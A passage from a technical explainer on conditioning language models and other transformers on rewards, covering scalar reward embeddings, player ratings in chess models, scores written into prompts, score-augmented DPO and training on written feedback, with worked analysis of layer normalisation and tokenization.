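4. **Shift the positions.** GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each place in the sequence, numbered from 0 to 1,023. The reward takes place 0 and the text moves from places 0–4 to places 1–5. The longest text the model can handle falls from 1,024 tokens to 1,023.
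5. **Leave the reward out of the loss.** During training, the code compares the model's predictions with a list of the correct tokens. The reward isn't in the vocabulary, so the list needs an "ignore" entry in its place. The model's output at the reward's position still counts, because it predicts the first token of the text.

Chua said the linear function was simple and the annoying part was shifting the positions, masks and labels. To generate text, the code computes e(r) for the target reward and puts it before the prompt. All later tokens can attend to that vector, so it only needs to appear once.

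The method adds as many parameters as a pair of control tokens, because w and b are each as long as one embedding. A reward of 0 gives the vector b, and a reward of 1 gives w + b. These vectors act as control tokens for the two ends of the scale, and every score in between gets a mixture of them. For 0.8, the mixture is one fifth of the vector for 0 plus four fifths of the vector for 1. This does not establish how well a transformer can use such a mixture.

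### The benefits Chua expected

Chua acknowledged that discrete tokens would be easier, but gave two reasons to prefer a scalar. One is that a user can ask for a higher reward than any in the training data. If the highest reward in training was 1, the user can set the target to 2, an idea Chua credits to Tomek Korbak, first author of the work on "good" and "bad" tokens. The formula then gives the vector 2w + b, which did not occur in training, whereas a set of control tokens has no entry above the top level. The model may not respond to this vector with better text, and Chua posed whether it would as a question.

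His other reason is that training might be more efficient, because cutting a reward into levels discards information. In the example of the four replies, C and D would get different numerical labels, so the model could learn to treat them differently. Chua marked this benefit as "yet to be empirically shown?", and the post reports no experiment on it. The argument also assumes that small differences in score reflect real differences in quality. If the reward model learned from noisy human judgements, they may be mostly noise.

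The developer also doesn't have to choose a threshold, though Chua does not list this advantage. With Korbak and colleagues' method, each new threshold requires relabelling the data and training another model. A model that takes the score itself needs only one training run. The user can try different targets afterwards, but has to know which scores are realistic.

Published attempts with ordinary text are hard to find. Ashed00's *Model Card for Toxic Text GEN* describes a hobby project that finetuned GPT-2 as a decision transformer, with a toxicity level from 0 to 1 as the return-to-go. Its developer calls the text "not very coherent" and blames a lack of varied training data and computing power. Giulio thought, but did not claim to know, that CICERO, Meta's system for playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, did something similar with players' ratings when it learned dialogue.

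### Player ratings in chess models

Chess provides much better evidence. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a model that treats a game as a text and each move as a token. It started with GPT-2 medium's architecture and weights, plus new embeddings for 1,968 possible moves, and was trained on 91 million games between people. The label is the players' Elo rating, which measures strength and runs from about 500 for beginners to 3,000 for top professionals.

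Zhang and colleagues considered one control token for each rating and saw two problems. Each token would have few games to learn from. Separate tokens also wouldn't express that players 5 points apart are close in strength and players 500 points apart are not. They instead learned a "weak" vector for a rating of 500 and a "strong" vector for 3,000, and mixed the two for every rating k in between:

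e(k) = γ × e(weak) + (1 − γ) × e(strong), with γ = (3000 − k)/2500

A player rated 1,500 gets 60% of the weak vector and 40% of the strong one. The result is called a soft control token, and two of these, one for each player, come before the moves. The formula can be rearranged as w k + b, with w = (e(strong) − e(weak))/2500, so this is the same linear map as in conditionme.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the number controls how well Allie plays by having it play people online with its rating set to match each opponent's. A well-calibrated program should then perform at about the opponent's level. For comparison, they used Maia, a set of nine networks each trained on players in a different rating band, and picked the network closest to the opponent's rating.

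| System | Average gap in Elo | Largest gap | Performance against players rated 1,100 | Performance against players rated 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest of nine networks | 146 | 336 | 1,251 | 2,138 |
| Allie, rating input only | 127 | 351 | 1,134 | 2,136 |
| Allie, with search adapted to the position | 49 | 95 | 1,196 | 2,528 |

One network with a numerical input matched its opponents' strength about as well as nine separate networks did. The input worked well at the low end of the scale, but a model asked to play at 2,500 performed more than 350 points below that, and only looking ahead through possible moves closed the gap. Conditioning on strength can't give a network an ability it lacks, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that it may not be enough to match strong players.

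This differs from conditioning text on a reward. An Elo rating describes the player, and a strong player can play a bad game, whereas a reward scores the particular text. Maia also has a different architecture and doesn't take in the earlier moves, so the comparison with it doesn't show how soft tokens compare with ordinary ones in the same model.

*ChessGPT* (2023) tested ratings written as text in the prompt of a language model finetuned on chess. Changing the rating did not noticeably change the model's play, and the model attended little to that part of the prompt. The comparison with Allie seems to favor the embedded number, but the two models also differ in their data and training.

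The more recent chess models are not text models. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) use Allie's mixing formula with end points at 0 and 5,000. Their network takes in the 64 squares of the board, and each square also carries the two players' rating vectors, of 128 numbers each. The model predicts the move a person made 57.1% of the time, compared with 55.7% for Allie without search. Monroe and colleagues note that plain numbers would give the network the same capacity, but they chose vectors because a vector could also represent one person's style of play. The width of 128 made no difference to performance.

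A rating can also enter deeper in the network. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines Maia-2, a single-network successor to Maia. In each transformer block, Maia-2 adds a term computed from the players' skill vectors to the attention queries, which determine what each position in the sequence draws from the others. The rating affects how the network relates features of the board to one another, without taking up a place in the sequence. With the board and the weights held fixed, moves generally improve as the rating rises. In a language model, this design would avoid shifting token positions and masks, but it would require changing the attention layers.

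### Giving the model the reward function's settings

In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026), Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel tell the agent how its reward will be calculated. Despite the method's name, they don't tell it how much reward to get.

Rewards for simulated robots usually combine several measured parts, such as speed and effort. A simple version is:

reward = ψ₁ × speed − ψ₂ × effort

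The agent receives the weights ψ₁ and ψ₂ as input. If a user raises ψ₂, the agent should move more economically while trying to get as much reward as it can under the new formula. With a decision transformer, the reward formula stays fixed and the user asks for a higher or lower total. For text, a user of Nauman and colleagues' approach would tell the model how much brevity counts relative to accuracy, whereas a user of reward conditioning would ask for a score of 0.95.

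Their agent always acts under its normal reward weights and stores the separate parts of each reward. During training, the program recalculates the rewards of stored steps under other weights, so one stored experience can teach the agent about many objectives. By default, about half the updates use these alternatives, which come from multiplying each normal weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 or from borrowing the reward functions of related tasks.

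The extra training improved performance on the original objective by around 10% across 23 control tasks. On tasks with simulated dogs, the agent needed less than half as much experience. In three further tasks, Nauman and colleagues changed only the requested reward function after training. The agent's average score on the alternative objectives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for an agent trained on one objective. Control weakened as the request moved away from the normal objective, because the agent had seen little behaviour of the kind requested. The method did not help a small network.

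These results support numerical inputs less than the method's name suggests. In the main experiments on single tasks, Nauman and colleagues drew 1,024 sets of weights at the start and learned a separate embedding for each, which is closer to using 1,024 control tokens than to feeding in a number. They did this because their training procedure keeps separate scaling statistics for each reward function. Only the agents that learned from images received the continuous weights directly, and their final performance also rose by 10%.

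Nauman and colleagues also compared ways of telling the agent which reward function was active. Fixed vectors, learned embeddings and separate output layers all worked about equally well, and leaving the information out clearly hurt performance. But the test used a limited set of reward functions, all present in training, so the agent never had to handle a value between two it had been trained on.

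## The case for writing the reward or the feedback as text

A developer can also write the reward into the prompt as digits and leave the network unchanged. Pretraining data contains many marks and star ratings, so the model may already associate 9 out of 10 with better text than 6 out of 10. Some researchers replace the number with written criticism, arguing that a number leaves out most of what a critic has to say.

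### A score in front of the reply

Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) called their version conditional alignment in *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*. They finetuned a model with 8 billion parameters on instructions and example replies, and trained a reward model on human choices. They then used the reward model to score about 100,000 replies and rescaled the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each training text consisted of the instruction, a marker, the score to one decimal place and the reply. They trained with the ordinary next-token loss on the reply, with the instruction and the score as context.

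In one example, a user asks how to improve their time management. The model gave a numbered list of advice when the requested score was 5.0. At 0.0 it only asked what the user needed to do, and at −5.0 it wrote a garbled request for Python code. Most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5, but Hu and colleagues used 5.0 for their evaluation because they considered it better.

They compared conditional alignment with four alternatives on 160 prompts. GPT-4 rated the replies from 1 to 10.

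| Method | Use of the reward | Average GPT-4 rating | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | None | 6.45 | not given |
| Filtering | Drops replies scoring 0 or less | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Reward-weighted regression | Weights each reply in the loss | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional alignment | Writes the score in the prompt | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | Maximises the reward, with a KL penalty | 7.02 | 730 |

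Human reviewers also ranked conditional alignment and PPO about equally, ahead of the other methods. Reward-weighted regression came last, as it had on GLUE in Korbak and colleagues' experiment. Conditional alignment may save less compute when compared with a better PPO system, since Hu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was not fully optimised.

The reviewers judged how rich, clear and friendly the replies were, and ignored whether they were true. One prompt asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute. The conditional model answered 200 million. The PPO model answered 70 billion a day, which is about 49 million a minute. GPT-4 scored the first answer 9 and the second 7, mostly for the amount of explanation. The experiment also had no model trained with "good" and "bad" tokens, so it supports conditional training in general more than writing the reward as digits.

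### Several scores at once

With text, adding a second or third score only makes the prompt slightly longer. SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a list of attributes such as quality, humour and helpfulness. A user can therefore ask for a helpful reply with little humour, which isn't possible with a single overall score.

*HelpSteer* (2023) describes the procedure and applies it to Meta's open Llama 2 models. A smaller model learns to predict human ratings of each attribute and then labels a dataset of prompts and replies. The main model, with up to 70 billion parameters, trains on these replies with the labels as context. The HelpSteer version has nine attributes, rated from 0 to 4. Castillo and colleagues built a SteerLM-style baseline in which the prompt starts with the word "Attributes", followed by each attribute's name and level.

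*HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in SteerLM's training explicitly makes the replies match the requested attributes. Its revised method, SteerLM 2.0, uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each reply should be given those attributes, based on the attribute predictor's estimate of the probability that the reply has them. The method samples several replies from the original SteerLM model, then uses a KL loss to train the new model towards the calculated distribution.

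SteerLM did poorly in another comparison. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports that its SteerLM model moved far from the supervised model it started from and reached a very high perplexity, whereas a model trained on written feedback stayed close. The researchers used their own implementation of SteerLM, which differs from the original in several ways, so the numerical levels may not be the cause.

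Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used reward models in place of human attribute ratings in *Rewards-in-Context*. Their prompt ends with a marker and a number for each reward. The numbers are rescaled as in Hu and colleagues' method and rounded to one decimal place, which gives 51 values between −2.5 and 2.5. They criticise SteerLM for using only a few values, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 10, which they think may limit how well a model generalises to higher rewards.

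Yang and colleagues finetuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. The first was chat, using a dataset of 160,000 prompts and rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The second was summarising Reddit posts, with rewards for human preference and for faithfulness to the post. Few replies in the data scored well on two rewards at once, so they added an online stage. The model generated 20,000 replies with high reward targets, and the researchers discarded those that fell below the 70th percentile on every reward. They then trained on the rest and on original data selected by the same rule.

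With several rewards, a user's weights have to be converted into a score to request for each reward. Yang and colleagues request the maximum for any reward whose weight is at least 1/N, where N is the number of rewards, and scale the others in proportion. If a user gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness 0.3, they request the maximum for helpfulness and a score 60% of the way up the scale for harmlessness. Using the weights directly, by requesting scores 70% and 30% of the way up, did worse in their tests. It would also mean requesting middling scores on both rewards for a user who weights them equally.

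On both tasks, Rewards-in-Context achieved better trade-offs than reinforcement learning with a separate PPO run for each set of reward weights. It also beat Rewarded Soups, which trains one model per reward and averages the models' parameters. Rewards-in-Context took 153 GPU hours with two online rounds, compared with 1,477 for five PPO runs and 623 for Rewarded Soups. The trade-off comparisons rely on automatic reward models, so they measure success by the scores the methods were designed to raise.

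The summarising results also favour keeping varied data. The original Llama 2 wrote summaries that were faithful to the posts but that people liked less. Ordinary finetuning on preferred summaries made them better liked but less faithful, and PPO, which started from the finetuned model, struggled to recover the lost faithfulness. Yang and colleagues suggest that their model kept the original ability because asking for a high faithfulness score could bring it out.

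They also warn that a malicious user can request a harmful score. A developer could delete Lu and colleagues' tokens for the worst levels from the vocabulary but can't delete digits, so the only protection is to check or restrict what users put in the prompt.

### Scores during preference training

Many developers now train on pairs of replies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model during training. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is:

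−log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, regardless of how good either reply is. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* that DPO teaches the model to avoid a good reply that scores 8 if the other scores 9, and to write a bad reply that scores 1 if the other scores 0.

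One method puts an instruction such as "generate responses of score g" in the system prompt and trains on each preference pair twice, with g set to each reply's score in turn. If the two replies scored 9 and 8, the first is preferred when g is 9 and the second when g is 8. In effect, the model gets a reward of −(g − r)² for a reply that scores r, so it is penalized for scoring above g as well as below it. At generation time the user asks for 10, the top of the scale, so no reply can score too high.

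The training data came from UltraFeedback, a set of replies that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 10. The table gives results for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges whether each reply beats a reference reply. The scores show how often the model's replies win, corrected for length.

| Training | Score requested | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | none | 20.9% |
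| Ordinary DPO | none | 21.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 10 | 24.4% |
| DPO with scores in the prompt | 10 | 31.2% |
| DPO with scores in the prompt | 8 | 28.7% |
| DPO with scores in the prompt | 6 | 25.6% |

The ordinary DPO model gained about 3 points just from being prompted for a score of 10, which suggests that it had already learned something about scores. Training with scores added nearly 7 more. The method uses each pair twice, which doubles the dataset, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues still got 29.6% with only half the original pairs. They also got 32.6% by replacing GPT-4's scores with ones computed from an earlier DPO model's probabilities, so the method doesn't need an outside judge to score every reply.

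Language models supplied both the training scores and the test verdicts, so some of the gain may reflect what language models tend to rate highly. Gains were much smaller on six tests with known answers, including school maths and science questions. The average score on these tests was 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than with ordinary DPO for four models and 0.3 points lower for a fifth.

### Replacing the score with written criticism

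All these methods still reduce a judgement to one or more numbers before passing it to the model. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, argue that developers adopted this step because older reinforcement-learning algorithms required numbers, and that language models can do without it. They raise three objections to scalars.

A single scalar reward loses information about a reply's strengths and weaknesses. A critic might call one reply redundant but correct and another compact but full of typos, yet both could receive a reward of 0.8. Separate attribute scores would distinguish them, but only if the developer had thought to include brevity and spelling.

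They also argue that much feedback has no clear numerical value. People mix praise with complaints, express emotion, or write comments like "I'm not sure, maybe try again?" Any number assigned to that comment would be somewhat arbitrary.

Finally, rewards from different tasks are hard to compare. Positive feedback is much easier to get on a simple maths problem than on a difficult programming task, so training on both can favour the easy one. Developers can reduce this problem while still using numerical rewards by rescaling them within each task or ranking replies to the same prompt. Luo and colleagues' main experiments don't isolate the effect of the remaining imbalance.

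Their alternative is a feedback-conditional policy, a model that takes a piece of written feedback as its label and learns to write replies that would receive it. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (2023) is a forerunner. The ideal distribution has the same form as for any other label:

p(reply | prompt, feedback) ∝ p₀(reply | prompt) × p(feedback | prompt, reply)

Here p₀ is the starting model, and the last factor is the chance that the critic writes this feedback about this reply. Luo and colleagues show that this distribution is also the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning with β = 1 and log p(feedback | prompt, reply) as the reward.

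Nobody can compute that reward for a human critic, who supplies comments but no probabilities. Luo and colleagues therefore train on samples. The starting model writes a reply, the critic comments on it, and training maximises the average of log p(reply | prompt, feedback) over these examples. This is conditional training with a comment as the label. It treats praise, complaints and mixed comments the same way, so nobody has to sort them first.

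Text feedback might let a model combine what it learns from different comments. If some replies are "correct but slow" and others "fast but wrong", the model might follow the comment "correct and fast" even if it has rarely seen it. Luo and colleagues compare this with image generators, which can draw a banana surfing on the ocean after training on separate pictures of bananas and surfers.

### The online stage and the results

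The second stage lets the model learn from its own attempts:

1. The program picks a favourable comment from a pool and puts it before the prompt.
2. The model writes a reply.
3. The critic comments on that reply.
4. The model trains on the reply with the critic's new comment as its label, in place of the comment used to request it.

If the request was for a "correct and clear" reply and the reply is wrong, the model learns it as an example of a wrong reply, so it isn't taught that wrong answers count as correct.

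Luo and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. GPT-5-nano gave comments in two styles and a numerical score in a single response. The researchers used the scores to train a comparison model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and compares each reply's score with the group's average. They trained a second comparison model with rejection-sampling finetuning, which uses only correct replies. The table gives average accuracy.

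| Training | Five maths tests | Three general reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Correct replies only | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Written feedback, first stage | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Correct replies only, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Written feedback, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After both stages, written feedback did about as well as the best numerical method. Its lead of 0.3 points is too small to mean much, and each method did better on some of the individual maths tests. The result also depended on the training settings. With smaller batches of prompts and one update per batch, the written-feedback model averaged 35.3% on maths, below GRPO.

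The first stage taught the model to follow the comment. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy was 68.5% with a fully positive comment and 17.1% with a fully negative one, compared with 63.8% for the starting model. A comment that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code to 74.3%. The same comments hardly changed the behaviour of the standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen. As with Korbak and colleagues' tokens, training on bad replies therefore didn't stop the model from writing good ones on request.

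GPT-5-nano gave the written-feedback model lower scores than the GRPO model late in training, although the two were about equally accurate. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their model was less prone to exploiting the scorer's quirks. The data fit that interpretation, but they didn't check the replies for specific exploits.

Luo and colleagues overstate their case when they say the method works without verifiers, conversion to scalars or data filtering. The training loss contains no reward, but they needed correctness labels and scalars to set up the experiment. In the first stage, they sampled eight replies to each problem, dropped problems where all eight were right or all were wrong, and kept one right and one wrong reply for each remaining problem. They also used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to choose the favourable comments for the pool.

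### Who writes the feedback, and what to request

A reward model produces a number with little compute, while a useful comment takes a person or a capable model to write. Luo and colleagues found that replacing reviewer-style comments with vaguer ones in the style of ordinary users lowered average maths accuracy from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the starting model's 27.0%. GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, though, so real users' comments may be less reliable.

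In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) identify feedback quality as the main factor in performance and find that dedicated critic models do better than a model criticising itself. They also warn that a model trained to follow criticism may follow wrong criticism too. The field has no formal account of when written feedback is worth the extra resources it takes compared with a number.

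At generation time, a user of a model conditioned on numerical scores can ask for the highest score. Written feedback has no highest value, since "correct and concise" ranks neither above nor below "thorough and correct". Luo and colleagues therefore picked a favourable comment at random for each question. This caused a problem in the online stage when the pool included requests for conciseness. The model wrote short replies, the critic gave them favourable feedback for being concise, and training on that feedback made later replies shorter still. The average length kept falling until the researchers removed comments about length from the pool.

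Written labels also leave far fewer examples per label than quantile tokens do, since two critics rarely write the same sentence. The method works only if the model can already generalize between phrases that mean nearly the same thing, such as "clear and correct" and "accurate, easy to follow". It therefore suits finetuning a capable model better than training one from scratch, where Korbak and colleagues' tokens worked well.

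### Criticism that only the training process sees

Work in 2026 has mostly changed the method rather than repeated Luo and colleagues' experiment. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) objects that a feedback-conditional policy treats feedback as a goal. When a reply fails, the model learns that this kind of reply gets that criticism, but training doesn't use the criticism to identify which part of the reply was wrong.

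Self-distillation trains a model to work without feedback in its prompt by running the same model twice. The teacher copy sees the prompt with the feedback, and the student copy sees only the prompt. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses a related method, in which the model revises its answer after criticism and then learns to produce the revised answer at the first attempt. Users no longer have to choose what feedback to request, but they also can't ask for different kinds of reply.

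Detailed criticism seems to work well as text feedback. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) compared self-distillation from a step-by-step critique with self-distillation from a reference solution and with GRPO using a right-or-wrong reward. The critique beat GRPO by 16.1 points and the reference solution by 5.3. Since the reference solution is also text, the 5.3-point gap suggests that it matters whether the text addresses the model's own mistakes.

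*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) offers a possible explanation. When the teacher had a critique in its context, it changed its predictions where the student had made errors and gave more probability to words such as "Wait" and "However". When it had only the correct solution, its predictions changed no more at errors than elsewhere. Critiques the model wrote itself produced most of the improvement over GRPO that better-informed critiques did, so some tasks may not need a separate critic.

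Other researchers combine written feedback with numeric rewards. *MulFeRL* (2026) keeps a right-or-wrong reward and adds written feedback on failed attempts, where the reward gives little guidance because every failure gets the same score. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), a judge supplies both a reward and a comment. The model revises its draft using the comment, and GRPO trains it on the rewards for both versions.

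## Why a continuous reward is hard for a transformer to read

Mapping the reward to a vector with a linear function adds as many parameters to a language model as a pair of control tokens, and both designs put one vector in front of the text. Training can place each control token's vector anywhere, but the linear function places the vectors for all rewards on a single straight line. Later layers then have to turn a position on that line into a kind of text, and the way a transformer rescales its inputs makes this harder.

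### A table and a line

Control tokens give each reward level a separate vector. These vectors can represent any relation between reward level and text, but training updates each one only on text from its own level.

With the linear function e(r) = w r + b, every text trains w and b, so a text that scores 0.3 also helps set the vector for 0.95. This is useful if few texts score that high.

The line also limits what the next layer can detect directly. Much of a transformer's computation measures how far a vector points in some learned direction u. For the reward vector, the result is

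u·e(r) = (u·w) r + u·b

When a scalar reward r is embedded as a point on a line, the embedding's component along any direction rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same as r rises. Suppose that middling replies in the training data hedge a lot, while the best and the worst are both direct. A model with three reward tokens can give the middle token's vector a component that leads to hedging. With the scalar embedding, no component peaks in the middle, so later layers have to construct a feature that does.

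They can do this because each transformer block contains a feed-forward layer with a non-linear function. If that function is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, three hidden units can pick out one band of rewards:

bump(r) = ReLU(r − 0.4) − 2 ReLU(r − 0.5) + ReLU(r − 0.6)

The result is zero for rewards up to 0.4, rises to 0.1 at a reward of 0.5 and is zero again from 0.6 upwards. GPT-2 has enough capacity for this, with thousands of hidden units in each block, but training has to find the right weights. Picking out a band ten times narrower at the same height requires weights ten times larger.

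In *On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning*, Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko (2022) start from the same gap between what a network can represent and what training finds in practice. They work with tables of data, where each row might describe a house or a person. They describe two opposite solutions to one trade-off: a scalar input, which needs few parameters, and a separate entry for each value, which can express more.

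### How a small model bends the line

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph studied how a very small decision transformer uses the requested return. The model has one layer and two attention heads, and its input is only the current view and the requested return. It controls an agent on a grid, which gets a reward of up to 1 for reaching a green goal square, with less for a slow route, and −1 for walking into a wall or a moving obstacle. Joseph removed layer normalisation and tanh, a function that squeezes numbers between −1 and 1, to make the analysis easier, so the study shows the effect of the line without those complications.

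The return enters the model through one linear function. Joseph found that this function's vector pushes the model directly towards moving forward, with a dot product of about 1.13 with the direction that favours going forward over turning right. This push alone can't produce the correct behaviour, as the table of the model's learned behaviour shows.

| Requested return | Avoids walls | Avoids obstacles | Avoids the goal |
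|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | yes | no | yes |
| 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no |

A higher return has to make the agent more likely to move forward when the goal is ahead and less likely when an obstacle is ahead. The attention heads produce much of this difference. When an obstacle is ahead, one head attends to the view and ignores the return, so the return no longer makes moving forward more likely, and the information from the view makes it less likely. When Joseph disabled this head, the agent walked into obstacles at a requested return of 0.9. Disabling the other head led the agent to enter the goal from above at a requested return of −1.

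The model's achieved return follows an S-shaped curve as the requested return rises. The achieved and requested returns match near −1, 0 and 1, but not in between. This looks more like three learned behaviours than a continuous scale. However, the training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few small positive ones, which may explain the shape. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

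The study also includes a misleading numerical input. The view coded each kind of object as a number, with 6 for an obstacle and 8 for the goal, so a linear layer treated an obstacle as three quarters of a goal. Early versions of the model avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Unlike these codes, rewards have a real order, but a linear layer also spaces them evenly. The step from 0.1 to 0.2 moves the vector the same distance and direction as the step from 0.8 to 0.9, even if the first step removes insults and the second improves the argument.

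### What layer normalisation does to large rewards

Most transformers also contain layer normalisation, the rescaling step in the decision transformer:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / std(v)

The full version then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. GPT-2 normalises vectors before every attention layer and every feed-forward layer, so no layer receives the raw reward vector.

A four-entry vector is enough to show the effect. Let w = (1, −1, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 1, −1), so that e(r) = (r, −r, 1, −1). Its entries have mean zero and standard deviation √((r² + 1)/2). The last column of the table gives the angle between the reward vector and b.

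| Reward | Before normalisation | After normalisation | Angle from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 45° |
| 2 | (2, −2, 1, −1) | (1.26, −1.26, 0.63, −0.63) | 63° |
| 10 | (10, −10, 1, −1) | (1.41, −1.41, 0.14, −0.14) | 84° |
| 100 | (100, −100, 1, −1) | (1.41, −1.41, 0.01, −0.01) | 89° |

Normalisation gives all four vectors the same length, so only their direction still depends on the reward. Raising the reward from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 18 degrees, but raising it from 10 to 100 turns it by only 5. The vectors for all rewards above 100 lie within one degree of each other. A later layer could amplify these small differences, but only with very large weights.

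These figures come from the formula, not an experiment, and training can change w and b. In this example the angle is arctan(r |w|/|b|), where |w| and |b| are the lengths of w and b. If w were 100 times shorter, a reward of 100 would have the angle that a reward of 1 has in the table, but the angles for 1 and 2 would be about half a degree apart, so a single line can have fine resolution near 1 or near 100, but not both.

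The simplest remedy is to rescale the rewards before training so that most of them lie within a few units of zero, as Hu and colleagues did with the scores in their prompts. This works less well if a few rewards are far larger than the rest, because rescaling then pushes the others close together.

### Scaling in the decision transformer's code

The two halves of Chen and colleagues' released code handle this differently. For simulated robots, the code divides each return by 1,000, or by 10 for a task called Reacher, before passing it to the linear layer.

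The division has a large effect at the start of training. It turns the hopper's two targets, 1,800 and 3,600, into 1.8 and 3.6. With the code's random starting weights, w is about half as long as the sum of b and the time-step vector, so the two targets' vectors point about 19 degrees apart after normalisation. Without the division, they would point about 0.03 degrees apart. These angles are also calculated from the starting weights, and Chen and colleagues report no test without the scaling.

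For Atari games, the decision transformer's code passes the unscaled return through a linear layer and then through tanh. The layer starts with PyTorch's default weights, which for a single input are random values between −1 and 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.58. The input to tanh is therefore typically about 0.58 times the return. The table shows the size of this input for the target return in each game. It also compares the decision transformer's scores with those of the same network trained without a return input, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

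| Game | Target return in the code | Typical input to tanh | Score with return input | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | 12 | 106.1 | 85.2 |
| Breakout | 90 | 52 | 267.5 | 138.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,150 | 660 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 8,100 | 15.4 | 17.3 |

Tanh turns inputs of this size into almost exactly 1 or −1, so most of the vector's 128 entries start near one of these values at all four targets. When the agent in Qbert earns 100 points and the program lowers the target from 14,000 to 13,900, the vector hardly changes, so the countdown has almost no effect. Tanh is also nearly flat for these inputs, so training gets almost no signal for changing the weights.

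These calculations again use the starting weights, but the trained networks did respond to the return. Chen and colleagues found that the achieved return followed the requested one in every game. The return input also raised the average score in every game except Qbert, though the scores come from three training runs and vary widely. The networks may have learned to use the return because the return-to-go gets much smaller towards the end of an episode. Tanh still responds to small numbers, so training can adjust the weights on those steps.

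### Joining a model that already knows language

The decision transformer learns its return input with the rest of the model from the start of training. Chua's library adds a scalar input to a language model that did not learn what a position on this line means during pretraining. New control tokens have the same problem, which Korbak and colleagues reduced by initializing each token's embedding near the average of the existing embeddings. A developer could do the same for a scalar by setting b to that average and making w small. All rewards would then start as something like an ordinary token, and training would move them apart.

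The length of the reward vector also matters, despite the normalisation. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each input before the first normalisation. If the reward vector is much shorter than the position vector, the normalised result is nearly the same for every reward.

If the reward vector is very long, later blocks can do little processing at that position, because each block adds its output to the un-normalised vector and a small addition barely changes a long vector's direction. This can happen by accident when a one-input linear layer with PyTorch's default initialisation produces the reward vector. The standard deviation of that layer's initial weights is nearly 30 times the 0.02 that GPT-type models usually use for token embeddings.

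### A label that the model can also predict

A control token is in the vocabulary, so the model can take it as input and also assign it a probability. If the token comes after a text, this probability is the model's estimate of how good the text is. Maini and colleagues used such an estimate to discard unsafe continuations. A scalar reward has no vocabulary entry, and Chua's code leaves it out of the loss. The model therefore learns to write text for a reward of 0.95, but has no output that predicts a given text's reward.

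A developer can add an output layer that predicts the reward as a number. The decision transformer's code contains such a layer for the return, but the training loss excludes its output because Chen and colleagues found that predicting returns did not improve performance. A single number also summarizes an uncertain reward poorly. If half the replies to a prompt score 0 and half score 1, a model trained on squared error predicts 0.5, which no reply receives. A model that assigns probabilities to reward levels can represent both scores.

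Chen and colleagues trained one version of their model to predict returns, on a task with three rooms. The agent earns a reward for reaching a door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. The model updated its predicted probability of a reward as the episode went on, and it attended most to the moments when the agent picked up the key or reached the door.

Predicted returns can also help to choose a target. In another of the researchers' examples, a model was trained on random walks through a network of points, with a reward of −1 for each step before the goal. At every point, the model generated the highest return it predicted was possible from there, then an action to match. This produced the shortest paths, although the training data contained only random walks. If a model takes the return only as an input, someone has to supply a realistic target.

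### Why close numbers can have different digits

When the reward is written in the prompt, the model represents it with embeddings learned in pretraining, and the tokenizer determines which ones. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) notes that Llama 3's tokenizer has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 999. With such a tokenizer, a score of 0.9 would end in the token for 9, and a score of 0.899 in the token for 899. The scores are almost equal, but their last tokens have separate embeddings, and the lower score ends in the larger number. Hu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues avoided this particular problem by giving every score exactly one decimal place.

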